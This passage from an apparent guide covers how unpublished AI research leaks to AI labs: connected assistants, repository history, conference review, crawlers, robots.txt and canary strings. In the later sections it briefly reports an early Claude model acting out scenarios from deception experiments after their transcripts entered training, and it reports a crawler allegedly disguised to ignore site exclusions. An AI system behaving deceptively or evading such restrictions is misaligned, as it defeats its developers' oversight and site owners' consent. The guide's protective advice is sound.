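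The case does show how much an assistant may be able to read. Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that extensions had let Claude reach parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, 2026). A colleague who sent him a draft might therefore have exposed it to Claude without using Claude themselves. Mestre asked AI companies to require explicit consent, keep users' data clearly separate from training data, and let researchers audit which connected services an agent can open. He also expects models that institutions run themselves to become more important for sensitive research. He decided to stop using Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review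 article.

Invented names like "jumbotrons", his team's private nickname for the enzymes, could help researchers detect leaks. If a later model used such a name from somebody's private notes without prompting, that would be good evidence that the notes had entered its training data. The name's absence would prove little, because a model can learn from a document without repeating its unusual words.

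### Documents, code, talks and submissions

A researcher sharing a draft with colleagues should give access to their named accounts rather than send an open link, because anyone who receives an open link can forward it. The researcher should tell them whether they may show the draft to an AI assistant, and they should check whether an assistant connected to their files can already read it. A deleted sensitive paragraph may remain in the document's version history, so it is safer to copy the harmless text into a new file before sharing it more widely.

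Code repositories also keep their history. If the researcher uploads the cost experiments, deletes them, and later makes the repository public, readers can recover the deleted files from it. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, showed in 2024 that GitHub can expose code from a private copy of a repository after the owner makes the original public. The researcher should publish from a new repository containing only the files they mean to release. They should also check file names, saved notebook outputs and the online services that record training runs. A public graph called "cost saved by skipping examples" would reveal the idea even without the code.

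A coding assistant can read files from a private repository and send them to its provider. Anthropic's terms depend on which account the researcher signs in with, so using a personal account for an employer's project can put the work under consumer terms instead of business terms.

A talk can reach people who were not there through a recording, a photograph of a slide or an automatic note-taking service. The researcher should ask about recording beforehand and leave private results out of the slides, including hidden backup slides. If somebody asks how the researcher chose the training examples, an improvised answer can reveal more than the talk did, so it helps to prepare a truthful reply, such as "I'm not discussing that part yet."

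Submitting a paper can make it public before it is accepted. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, posts submissions online during review and leaves rejected and withdrawn papers up. In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview, the submission system that ICLR and many other conferences use, let people look up the names of anonymous authors and reviewers. Reviewers may also work for frontier labs, or paste a paper into a chatbot even if the conference forbids it. Researchers should submit only what they would let a lab read, and consider whether readers could reconstruct what they left out.

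When people at a party ask about an unpublished project, a prepared description is usually enough to answer them. Researchers can check an access list, like the ones Conjecture used, to see who already knows a result, but the list can't stop them from telling someone new when they have been drinking.

### Public text and training data

Once a researcher publishes something online, AI companies can collect it with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Some companies run their own crawlers, and many use the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large part of the web. The companies then remove duplicates and low-quality pages and train on much of what remains. A forum post can also enter the training data through a quotation, a mirror site or a dataset that someone else compiled.

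Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. An author who posts on somebody else's site usually cannot change this file, and it doesn't affect copies elsewhere or pages that a crawler has already collected. Crawlers can also ignore the file. Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University studied 130 crawlers in 2025 and found that they were less likely to obey stricter instructions. Some kinds, including those used for AI search, rarely checked the file.

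Cloudflare, which provides security services to websites, created new sites with instructions telling all crawlers to stay away, then asked Perplexity and ChatGPT about their contents. It reported that Perplexity still retrieved the pages, sometimes using a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser, while ChatGPT followed the instructions. Perplexity disputed the findings. Requiring a password protects a site much better than only asking crawlers to stay away.

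A canary string is a long random code that an author puts in a document so that AI developers can find the document and remove it from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes one in its files to keep models from learning the answers. OpenAI nevertheless reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Users later got Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4 to reproduce the canary string. This is good evidence that the developers had not removed every page containing it, although the models could have learned it from a page that merely discussed the string.

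Canary strings work only if developers filter their training data for them, and a summary that omits the string will pass through the filter. They also do not stop a lab's staff from reading the page. They are most useful for tests of AI behaviour that the author wants people to read but does not want models to learn from.

Researchers disagree about whether safety writing needs this protection. In the 2022 exchange mentioned earlier, Evan Hubinger thought it mostly good for AIs to read alignment research, because it could improve their ability to do such research more than their ability to advance capabilities. Another commenter replied that the benefit applied only to models that would do alignment work.

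John Wentworth thought that choosing which texts to keep out of training data would have very little effect, even if authors could do it easily. He argued that a powerful AI could work out the ideas itself, and that a small amount of text would not change the motives of one that strongly wanted to take over the world. But the commenter had asked about a different danger, that some texts might help developers build a dangerous model months sooner. Wentworth's argument doesn't cover that danger, which is the relevant one for the training shortcut.

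Later evidence suggests that large amounts of such text can affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it were in the fictional scenarios from the company's own experiments on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to well over 100,000 transcripts of the experiments that had entered the training data. The case does not contradict Wentworth's claim, which was about small amounts of text. Anyone releasing thousands of examples of deception therefore has a good reason to add a canary string, but the case matters much less for a single theoretical essay.

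### Which habits are worth the time

These precautions mainly prevent accidental leaks and will not stop a determined attacker, who could steal a laptop, trick the researcher into revealing a password, or hide malicious code in a software package. Disk encryption and a physical security key make some of these attacks harder, but a researcher who expects to be targeted by a government or a well-funded company needs help from security professionals.

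Nobody has measured how often unpublished results reach labs by each route, so this ranking by protection per hour is a judgement, and the times are rough:

| Rank | Habit | Time | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn off training in AI accounts and disconnect assistants from files, email and messages | 15 minutes | A lab's assistant collecting material the researcher never meant to send |
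| 2 | Write a two-sentence public description of the project and keep to it | 15 minutes | Slips in conversations, talks and applications |
| 3 | Share drafts with named accounts, and agree whether recipients may use AI on them | 10 minutes per draft | Forwarded links and exposure through colleagues' assistants |
| 4 | Publish code from a new repository | 30 minutes per release | Deleted experiments resurfacing |
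| 5 | Check who can read a submission, and when | 30 minutes per venue | Early or permanent publication |
| 6 | Use a local model for the sensitive parts | A day to set up, then slower work | A lab receiving those parts from the researcher |
| 7 | Add crawler exclusions and canary strings to public pages | An hour | Some training on text that people can already read |

The local model ranks low because it takes so much time, although it prevents the most direct way for work to reach a lab, which is through a researcher's prompts. A researcher who wants daily AI help with a result as sensitive as the training shortcut should set one up before typing the first prompt, since they may not be able to take back what they have already sent.
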